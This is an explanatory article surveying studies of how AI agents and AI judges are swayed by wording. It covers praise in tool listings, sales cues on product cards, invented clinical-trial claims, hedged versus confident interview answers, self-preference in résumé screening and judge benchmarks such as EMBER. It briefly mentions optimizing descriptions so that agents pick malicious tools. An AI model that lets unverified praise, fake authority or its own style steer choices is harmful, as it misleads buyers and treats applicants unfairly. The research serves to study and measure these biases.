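Longer descriptions that explained the inputs or outputs also tended to get more calls than brief ones. Of Li and colleagues' 30 estimates across models and tasks, 21 showed a clear gain and none showed a clear loss. Such explanations help an agent use the tool correctly, which is a better reason than praise to prefer a listing.

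When a request involved copying someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second. Wang similarly found that models never overlooked a plain mismatch in region or language. But Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of praise, so their experiments can't show whether these models would still reject an unsuitable tool if it were praised. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, and an agent that reasons before choosing might behave differently.

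### Why every provider gains by adding praise

The measured effects are large enough to make praising a tool worthwhile for its provider. The earlier example of two competing tools assumed, for illustration, that praise multiplies a tool's weight by 3. The measured rise in how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the praised tool, from 47% to 90%, corresponds to a factor of about 10.

Suppose two equally good tools compete for calls worth $1,000 a month, and the agent's choices follow this factor. The amounts are invented, and each cell shows what the first provider earns before paying for copywriting.

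| | Rival's listing is plain | Rival's listing has praise |
|---|---|---|
| First provider's listing is plain | $500 | $91 |
| First provider's listing has praise | $909 | $500 |

Adding praise earns the first provider another $409 a month whatever the rival does, so it is worth adding if it costs less than that, which is 82% of the $500 that an even split would bring. A sentence such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" costs almost nothing to write, so both providers end up in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

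For any number of tools N and any factor κ, Wang derives the highest cost at which praise still pays when everyone else uses it. A provider that joins in receives 1/N of the calls. One that stays plain has a weight of 1 against a total of κ(N − 1) + 1. Dividing the difference between these two shares by 1/N gives the highest cost as a fraction of an even share:

highest cost = (κ − 1)(N − 1) / [κ(N − 1) + 1]

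With a factor of 10 and five tools, a provider that kept a plain description while its four rivals added praise would receive 1/41 of the calls, about 2%, instead of 20%, a loss of 36/41, or 88%. The pressure to add praise therefore grows slightly with the number of competitors, if the factor stays the same in longer lists, which Wang's main study didn't test.

The factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen is uncertain. It was about 23 in nano on the original tasks, but only about 6 in nano and 5 in mini on the held-out tasks, and it depends on where the tool appears in the list. Even a factor of 5, though, would raise a tool's share of an evenly split two-tool market from one half to five sixths, a gain worth far more than the cost of adding a sentence.

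Providers of unsuitable tools also have an incentive to add praise wherever a numeric limit is easy to miss. In the web search task, praise raised the share of nano's calls that went to the tool with too few results from 8% to 68%. Praise doesn't help a tool that covers the wrong region win requests like the one for Nairobi, but its provider can still add praise to win other requests.

Some researchers have gone beyond ordinary sales language and optimized descriptions to attract calls, even for malicious tools.

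## Experiments in which AI agents choose between products

Praise can determine which tool an agent calls, but the tool experiments didn't measure how large a disadvantage a phrase can offset. Experiments with products can measure this as a difference in price. Buecheler and colleagues showed models two product cards with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but with one extra sentence on one card. They asked which product the model would recommend to a customer, then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence.

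### The price that cancels a cue

Buecheler and colleagues call their measure the cue's price-equivalent. It is the smallest price premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue no more than half the time:

price-equivalent = min { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

Here g is the premium as a percentage of the original price, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue, averaged over both orders. The researchers tested eight premiums (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%) and drew straight lines between the results to find the premium at which S(g) crosses 50%. If a model chose the product in 60% of trials at a 12% premium and in 40% at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 15%. The researchers ran 1,152 trials for each cue, with 24 at each premium for each of six pairs of headphones.

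For GPT-4o, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, so it offset a price difference of about $17 on a $130 item. The next table gives GPT-4o's results for headphones.

| Sentence added to one product | Share at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
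| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "A product that people love." | 50–95% | 1.1% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

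At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones with a printed serial number almost as reliably as headphones said to have 100,000 customers. But a 2% price rise canceled the effect of the serial number, while it took a 21.4% rise to cancel the effect of the customer claim. Six of the study's conditions won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, and the price rises needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

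The two measures can rank cues in opposite orders. The scarcity claim won more ties than the sentence about buyers who keep the product, but its price-equivalent was only a fourteenth as large. This happens because some cues also make the model less sensitive to price. Without a cue, each 1% increase in a product's price cut the odds that GPT-4o would choose it by about two thirds. The cut was about a quarter with the 10,000-customer claim and about a tenth with the sentence about buyers who keep the product.

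Claims of popularity had little effect unless they mentioned a best-selling model and 10,000 customers. The wording and the number changed together, so the results can't show which mattered. GPT-4o responded to the endorsers' field of expertise. For coffee machines, "Recommended by coffee experts" had a price-equivalent of 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for "Recommended by audio experts".

These percentages are rough. For the 10,000-customer claim, they ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones, and from 10.2% to 17.7% across four ways of asking the question. The gap between a scarcity claim and an expert endorsement is much larger than this variation, but the gap between 19.8% and 21.4% is not.

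### Why empty praise can win ties and be worth almost nothing

The phrase "A product that people love" was worth 1.1% of the price, or about $1.40 on a $130 item. This is compatible with the tool experiments, in which a single superlative raised a tool's share of calls by 31 to 39 percentage points. A phrase can determine the choice between equally priced products, where it may be the only difference, and still be worth almost nothing when prices differ, because price is a better basis for choosing. GPT-4o responded to very small price differences. When two identical products without cues differed in price by 2%, it chose the more expensive one in only 2% of trials.

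Empty praise can therefore still shift sales between equally good products at the same price. It may also outweigh disadvantages that are harder to notice than a price. Both product cards list their prices in dollars, whereas Wang's agents had to compare a tool's limit with what the request needed. Praise led those agents to make more wrong choices. The two studies also used different models, and "A product that people love" is milder than "world-class", so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of disadvantage.

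### When paying more for an endorsement is a mistake

Paying more for an endorsed product can be reasonable, because an endorsement can carry information. Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true of its product. Their experiment doesn't determine how much more a buyer should pay for a genuine endorsement, which might reasonably be 5% or 20%.

The sentences about keeping and returning a product state the same fact, yet GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price, about $29 more on a $130 item, for the product with the favorable wording. It showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", however. The word "returns" may have made the rival product look worse, but that would also be an effect of presentation.

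Tasks with a correct answer offer another way to identify errors. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), authority cues such as a famous affiliation reduced models' accuracy in reviewing academic papers, by as much as 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Such cues also made models less reliable in a shopping task.

A dishonest seller can write the same endorsement as an honest one, so a price-equivalent of 19.8% also measures how much a false endorsement could cost a buyer.

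### Why the models are hard to rank

The next table shows the price-equivalents of four cues for seven models. The second column gives the share of trials in which each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10% and neither had a cue.

| Model | Chose the pricier identical product | 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Few left in stock | Buyers keep it |
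|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | Over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the product with 100,000 customers even at more than double the price. This doesn't mean that the claim had an exceptionally strong influence on it. In a simple model of choice, a price-equivalent is a ratio:

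price-equivalent = appeal added by the cue / appeal lost per 1% of price

A cue's price-equivalent depends on how strongly the model reacts to price. If a cue adds 2 units of appeal and each 1% increase in price removes 0.5 units, the price-equivalent is 4%. If each 1% removes only 0.1 units, it is 20%. Nova Micro barely reacted to price, choosing the more expensive of two identical products in 37% to 50% of trials at every price difference from 2% to 80%.

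GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare because both almost always avoided the more expensive of two identical products. The expert endorsement was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the endorsed product 100% of the time and Claude chose it 75% of the time. Both measures suggest that the endorsement influenced Claude less. But Claude's results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 0% to more than 26%, so its low average doesn't mean that it resists endorsements in general.

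The models also differ in age. Buecheler and colleagues collected the main results in July 2026, but GPT-4o, which they tested most thoroughly, dates from 2024, as do GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Nova Micro. The two Claude models and Jev are newer. The study included no later OpenAI model, so GPT-4o's large price-equivalents may not apply to its successors.

### Cues that compete with ratings and prices

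Matched product cards omit most of the information shoppers normally use. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 17 models in a simulated online store with real product listings. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. The researchers inserted one of ten sentences below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

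They ran the experiment first with products that differed somewhat in rating and price, then with pairs that had equal ratings, and finally with those same pairs at equal prices too. The table shows how many percentage points a higher rating added to a product's chance of being selected in the first setting, and how many the inserted sentences added in each setting.

| Who chose | Higher rating | Sentence, ratings and prices differ | Sentence, ratings equal | Sentence, both equal |
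|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +62 | +13 | +22 | +53 |
| o3 | +78 | +8 | +19 | +48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +47 | +37 | +44 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +49 | +31 | +37 | +56 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +31 | +34 | +62 |
| People | +5 | +10 | Not tested | Not tested |

For GPT-5, the sentences had about four times as large an effect when ratings and prices were equal as when they differed. This supports the idea that cues matter most when little else distinguishes the products. But Claude Sonnet 4 still responded strongly to the sentences when ratings and prices differed, so for some models cues do more than break ties.

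The averages reflect more than the effect of confident wording. Two of the ten sentences offered free shipping or a free second item, which have real value. Two others were negative, such as a warning that the product couldn't be returned, and the researchers counted these as favoring the rival. The most effective sentence named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which would be good evidence if it were true.

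The comparison with people is weaker than it appears in the table. Thirty participants made 50 choices each, and the effect of ratings on their choices was too small to distinguish from zero. They may have judged the products mainly on other features. Still, the agents relied much more than the participants did on the few signals the researchers varied.

An agent's response to endorsements also depends on what it is told about the user. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of endorsements almost disappeared. When they told agents that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them almost every time. A model that follows an endorsement without such information is relying partly on an assumption about what the user wants.

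### Labels from the store and claims from the seller

A store can also attach its own labels to products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models mock results pages, each with eight products, and asked them to buy one that would suit a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

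They then estimated how much each change multiplied a product's weight in the model's choice. If a product starts with a 10% share and a label multiplies its weight by m, then:

new share = 0.1m / (0.9 + 0.1m)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's weight by about 6.7, enough to raise its share from 10% to about 43%. The next table shows the same calculation for other changes.

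| Change to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Label saying few items remain | No clear change | No clear change | 7.3% |

The "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to select a product, so they appear to discount paid promotion. The "Overall Pick" label made them more likely to select it. The store awards that label and a seller can't simply write it into a description, so the difference in treatment is sensible if the store awards it on merit. A seller's own claim that a product is "best-selling" lacks both the credibility of a store's pick and the warning that a "Sponsored" label gives.

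"Overall Pick" offset price increases of 92% for Claude, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. These figures are much larger than most from the matched product cards, partly because price affected choices less in this store. The products differed in brand, features and ratings, and a 1% price increase reduced a typical product's chance of selection by only about 1.6% to 2.2%. The price increase a cue offsets among nearly identical products therefore can't predict how much it will offset in a store with varied ones.

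Allouah and colleagues also had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer. Three quarters of the individual tests showed no significant change, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. The rewrites could change the order and relevance of the facts as well as the tone, so these gains don't measure the effect of confident wording alone.

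### Claims that make a product less likely to win

Some common sales phrases make a product less likely to be recommended. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to recommend products from a list of ten. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite one product's description to include a particular kind of appeal and paraphrase the others so that the first wouldn't stand out. They repeated each test 100 times and compared the results with those for the original list.

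For coffee machines, claims that stock was running out lowered the recommendation rate by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Claims that a product was exclusive lowered it by 24 to 28 points. Popularity claims raised the rate by 11 to 20 points in four of the models, and advertised discounts raised it by 10 to 23 points in all five. Expert endorsements led some models to recommend the endorsed products more often and others less often.

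These ranges overstate the typical effect because Filandrianos and colleagues averaged only the products with statistically significant changes. With 100 runs before the rewrite and 100 after it, a change near 50% must be about 14 points or more to be significant, so the averages leave out many smaller changes. For example, the 14-point fall for scarcity in Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages only six of the ten coffee machines.

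Popularity claims also worked on real Amazon listings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended three laptops in 12%, 2% and 12% of runs before the rewrite, and in 30%, 13% and 32% after it. The researchers estimated that such a claim could offset a rating 0.27 stars lower.

Advertising a discount without changing the price led to significant gains for more products than halving the price without mentioning it, even though the advertised discounts averaged only about 26%. A model that sees only the current price can't tell that it was halved, but it can compare it with the prices of the other nine products. A buyer would also benefit more from the real price cut.

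The effect of scarcity varied by model. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones that had only a few left 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them 19% of the time. A model that avoids such products may be giving less weight to sales pressure, or it may be avoiding something that could sell out before the customer orders it. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

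### Invented evidence against a famous brand

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave models lists of ten skincare products, one from a famous brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all the specifications were equal, the models recommended the famous brand in all 670 trials. But in direct comparisons, an invented brand needed a rating advantage of only less than 0.1 stars to win half the time.

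Chu and Hou then kept the specifications equal and added marketing claims to the invented brand's description. Without these claims, the brand won about 4% of direct comparisons. With moderately strong claims, it won 73% when the claims cited experts and research, 51% when they cited satisfied customers and 12% when they stressed limited stock. The next table shows how often the brand won with weaker and stronger appeals to authority.

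| Claim for the invented brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists gave input | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| Dermatologists helped develop it, and a clinical trial with 120 participants supports it | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| A Stanford partnership, a journal article, an award and 97% approval from dermatologists | 9% | 93% | 100% |

The strongest claims backfired with Claude, possibly because they seemed implausible. Adding customer claims to the moderate appeal to authority also lowered Claude's rate from 55% to 21%, but raised GPT-4o mini's to 91%. Chu and Hou tested only three strengths, each with different content, so their results can't show whether Claude reacted to the number of claims or to a particular one.

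Besides its confident wording, the moderate claim reports a successful clinical trial, which would be a good reason to choose a skincare product. The main problem is that the researchers invented the trial. The models treated the claim as true without checking it, although it could be checked.

Chu and Hou express the effect of the authority claim as the rating advantage that would give the same win rate. Invented brands won 64.3% of choices with an advantage of 0.1 stars and 76.7% with 0.2 stars, so the authority claim's 73.3% corresponds to about 0.17 stars. By the same method, the claim was worth a 15.3% discount. Claude differed from these averages in that higher ratings never raised the invented brand's share above 42.5%, but the invented trial raised it to 55%.

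Chu and Hou also varied how many of the nine invented brands made the moderate authority claim. When only one brand made it, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine made it, the famous brand's share was 93.8%, leaving about 6% for the invented brands combined. Invented brands that made no claim received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between tool providers, but their figures only partly fit that description. Each brand gains by adding the claim, and the gain shrinks as others copy it. But the invented brands received no recommendations when none of them made the claim, so they were slightly better off rather than worse off when all of them made it, unless writing the claims cost more than the extra sales were worth. The first brand to make the claim lost the most once the others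 had copied it.

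## How models score job applicants who hedge and those who sound sure

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give job applicants lower scores for hedging. They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and paired each with a hedged and a confident answer meant to have the same content. One hedged answer begins "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving", and the confident version begins "My greatest strength is problem-solving".

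Seven open models rated the answers in simulated interviews of ten randomly chosen questions, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 meant that the answer met the job's requirements. Each model then read its own ratings and reasons and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. The researchers ran 20 interviews in each style with each model.

All seven models rated confident answers higher than hedged ones, with overall averages of 3.276 and 2.610. They also more often rejected the hedging candidates or advanced them only with reservations. These final decisions add little independent evidence, because each model had access to its own lower ratings when it decided.

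The study's abstract gives the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but that figure uses the wrong base:

(3.276 − 2.610) / 3.276 ≈ 20%

(3.276 − 2.610) / 2.610 ≈ 26%

Hedged answers scored an average of 0.67 points lower than confident ones, a sixth of the scale's range, and the two averages fell on opposite sides of "meets requirements". That makes the hedged answers about 20% lower, or the confident ones about 26% higher, but neither percentage means much because the scale starts at 1. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the hedged answers would be 29% lower.

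Some of the gap in scores may come from differences in content. In one pair of answers about balancing several projects, both candidates described prioritizing by urgency and impact, but only the confident one mentioned task management tools. The rubric rewards depth and examples, so a fair grader might prefer the confident answer. Kharchenko and colleagues checked the pairs by hand. They also note that the models' feedback mentioned missing detail in 53 of 66 confident interviews and 60 of 66 hedged ones, which they take as a sign that the content was similar. But criticism this common is a poor way to detect a moderate difference in content.

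The researchers didn't deliberately add words such as "definitely" to the confident answers, so the score gap measures a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for emphasis.

### When a hedge is evidence about an applicant

Whether the penalty for hedging is unfair depends on the interview question. Kharchenko and colleagues wanted models to give equal ratings to a candidate who "learned about your recent expansion" and one who would only "believe I saw something about a recent expansion". An employer who wants to know whether candidates did their research has a reason to prefer the first. But when the question is where candidates see themselves in five years, "I hope to grow my skills" is a reasonable answer because the future is uncertain. When AI judges or reward models score hedged answers to factual questions, researchers can compare the hedge with the correct answer, but many interview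 questions don't have one.

Kharchenko and colleagues worry that penalizing hedges will disadvantage women. They cite research suggesting that women's hedging reflects learned communication habits more than real doubt. If so, a hedge from a woman is weaker evidence of poor knowledge than a model's scoring might imply.

The average difference between men and women is small, though. In the interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies and found that women's language was more tentative by 0.23 standard deviations. If tentativeness is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time.

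How much people hedge also depends on the topic. According to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, the researcher Nicholas Palomares found no difference between how tentative men and women were in emails about neutral subjects such as restaurants. People became more tentative when a topic made them think about gender and didn't fit their own gender. Software could be such a topic for some women in a job interview.

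To estimate roughly how much this might affect average scores, suppose the test answers contained 50 hedges per 1,000 words and the penalty grows in proportion to the rate of hedging. The 1.78 extra hedges would then lower the average woman's score by 0.67 × 1.78 / 50, or about 0.02 points. Applicants of either gender who hedge in every answer would lose far more. The experiment didn't vary the candidates' gender.

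### Three attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues first told the models to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not they contained hedges. They then added three example pairs and asked the models to explain their reasoning. Finally, they trained five of the models further. The table shows the gap in rating points between confident and hedged answers after each step.

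| Model | No correction | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | Not trained |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | Not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
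| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Average of all seven | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | – |
| Average of the five trained | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.421 | 0.228 |

The instructions helped on average but widened the gap in some models. With only 20 interviews per condition, some of these changes may be due to chance.

Kharchenko and colleagues report that training cut the gap by 66%, but they compare five trained models with a starting average for all seven. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two untrained models, had by far the largest gap, which raised that starting average. Among the five trained models, the gap fell by 59%.

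A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better grading. Training pushed each model to minimize this quantity:

loss = 0.5 × (s₁ − s₂)² + 0.5 × D + 0.2 × H + 0.01 × (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the expected scores of the hedged and confident answers, D is the difference between the model's probabilities for the five ratings, and H is the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. No term rewards an accurate rating. A model that treated all answers identically and rated them all 1 would have the lowest possible loss. Kharchenko and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models still rated good answers above bad ones.

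### Why changed decisions do not prove a preference

Wording unrelated to confidence also affects the scores models give. When Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from answers, as some learners of English do, scores changed significantly in four of the seven models.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, studied sensitivity to presentation more broadly, using résumés. They invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. Each candidate had a bullet-point résumé and four altered versions of it. One added redundant text, one turned the bullets into paragraphs, one polished the prose as an AI tool would, and one imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document.

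An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact, added an unsupported skill or revealed the candidate's intended level. Of 510 résumés, 505 passed. This is stricter than reading pairs by hand, but it can only catch changes to the facts it covers.

Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared the scores in pairs. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its decisions changed when the presentation changed. Across the six models, that share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

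Like the measures of changed verdicts described earlier, this one doesn't show the direction of a change, and it also counts moves into or out of a tie. More importantly, both candidates in a comparison had the same kind of résumé, so a polished one never competed with a plain one. If a model added five points to every polished résumé, both candidates would gain equally and keep their order, so the measure would show no change despite the model's strong preference for polish. A model that added or subtracted points at random would change many decisions without preferring any style.

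Chen and Xiao found that extraction errors changed 47.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions and AI polish changed 40.4%. Text garbled by extraction errors hardly sounds more confident than a clean résumé, so this result is better described as instability than as a preference for confidence.

### Do models reward confidence or their own style?

Other experiments compare polished text directly with plainer text, but they also change who wrote it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had language models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the stronger candidate.

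Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the other text. After they adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, this difference ranged from 67% to 82% in the larger models. GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary over the human one about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring rounds with four interview places for ten résumés, candidates who used the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

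The model-written summaries often contained more facts. In one example, the applicant described a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4o's version mentioned a degree, two languages and several previous jobs. The evaluating model received only the summaries, so preferring the more informative one was reasonable.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which models revised the applicant's own summary without adding or removing any claims. Self-preference fell but still exceeded 90% in some models. The revisions still sound more confident than the originals. For example, GPT-4-turbo changed "Motivated" to "Highly motivated" and "Solid team player" to "Proven team player". A model could prefer the revision because it is in the model's own style, praises the applicant more strongly or is clearer. The statistical adjustment includes a general score for confident, high-status language,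 but that score may miss such small changes.

A model's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, by 39 points before adjustment and about 18 after. GPT-4o may have responded to a style that many models share, or to better or more promotional writing.

The remedies don't settle the question either. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text and to focus on content, self-preference fell from 79% to 30% in LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. But the instruction to focus on content could also have reduced the effect of confident wording.

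Letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o reduced its self-preference to 30%, but two voters choosing at random would have reduced it to 41%. Random voters would disagree with each other half the time, leaving the decision to GPT-4o, and would otherwise be equally likely to confirm or outvote it. One of the small models had no measurable self-preference and its choices were almost unpredictable, so the vote may also have made the panel worse at recognizing the better summary.

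### What people choose from the same texts

If AI-written text is better, people should prefer it too. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had people and models choose between products, between scientific papers and between films. In each choice, a person had written one description and a model had written the other. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model's description.

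| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people is largest for products, where people usually preferred the human description. For papers and films, people also liked GPT-4's text, so quality may explain part of the models' preference. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, and they could state no preference, which lowered the share choosing the model's text. With GPT-3.5's product descriptions, leaving out those answers raises that share from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' 66%.

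GPT-4 wrote its product descriptions from a list of facts, with an instruction to make them attractive to buyers. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), also used an instruction to write an ordinary product listing, because the sales instruction had produced overstated descriptions. Across eight models, GPT-4's text won an average of 83% of comparisons with either instruction. GPT-3.5's text won 66.5% with the sales instruction and 61% with the ordinary one.

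Deliberate salesmanship therefore seems to explain little of the preference for GPT-4's text. But the second instruction also left out the product's title, and GPT-4 may write promotional listings without being asked.

### How to separate style from confidence

Researchers have tested whether AI judges favor their own answers because those answers are familiar. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own work among the most predictable answers to coding problems, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no bias. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03. Familiarity may therefore explain most of the bias on health questions but much less of it on coding problems.

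*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting different models' answers in one style reduced the models' preference for their own answers. This supports the idea that style explains the preference, but the rewriting may also have made every answer sound equally confident.

A better test would use four summaries of each applicant, all with the same facts. A person would write a plain one and a confident one, and a model would do the same. Comparing the two summaries by the same writer would measure the effect of confidence, and comparing two equally confident summaries by different writers would measure the effect of style. The person would have to write both versions without a model's help, because a model asked to make a text more confident might also make it sound more like a model.

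The most informative comparison would be between the person's confident summary and the model's plain one, because a preference for confidence would favor the first and a preference for familiar text would favor the second. Researchers could also measure how predictable each summary is to the evaluating model, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does for judges' preferences among model families. If confident summaries still won against equally predictable plain ones by the same writer, familiarity would be an unlikely explanation.

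## Tests of AI judges on answers known to be better or worse

Factual questions usually have a correct answer, unlike many interview questions. Researchers can therefore show an AI judge a right answer and a wrong one, change how confident each sounds, and count how often the judge picks the wrong one.

### The first tests, in 2024

Fake references were among the first cues researchers tried. Lukassen and colleagues report that Guiming Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges.

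In the same year, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a benchmark for hedges and certainty markers. The researchers took the 20 hedges and 20 certainty markers that language models use most often, had GPT-4o add them to existing answers, and had people check the results.

In one part of EMBER, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and one model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% when they had a certainty marker and 73.7% when they had a hedge. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, accepted 95.0% of the plain correct answers but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged (87.2% instead of 46.8%), so it seems to have treated the hedge as a reason to mark an answer incorrect.

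Some of these rejections may come from hedges that sound like a refusal. One answer in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then answers the question. A judge could reasonably be unsure whether to count that as an answer. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the correct answers when they were hedged.

The other part of EMBER pairs a correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows, for two of the five judges, how often each picked the correct answer, averaged over both orders of the answers.

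| Correct answer | Wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Plain | Certainty marker | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Plain | Plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Certainty marker | Plain | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Hedged | Certainty marker | 90.3% | 52.2% |
| Hedged | Plain | 88.3% | 46.8% |

Certainty markers made an answer less likely to be chosen. A hedged correct answer did slightly better against a wrong answer with a certainty marker than against a plain wrong one. Overall, these judges favored plain statements most and hedged ones least.

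Hedging hurts an answer more when correctness doesn't decide the choice. Llama-3-70B picked the correct answer in 88.5% of plain pairs and in 72.0% when only the correct answer was hedged. The researchers also had it compare answers from two GPT models of different strength, where both answers could be right or both wrong. It preferred the stronger model's answers in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

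People showed almost no such penalty. Three people judged each version of 100 answers, with the reference answer at hand. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and on those with certainty markers, and 87.0% of the time on hedged ones. The gap is one judgment in 300, but the sample is too small to rule out a penalty of a few percentage points.

CALM, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, added tests of invented citations and of cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. Lukassen and colleagues report that its judges favored answers with citations. But when they examined the released data, most of the citations seemed to belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. They wrote new citations, then repeated the test on newer models.

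### Assertive wrong answers against hedged right ones

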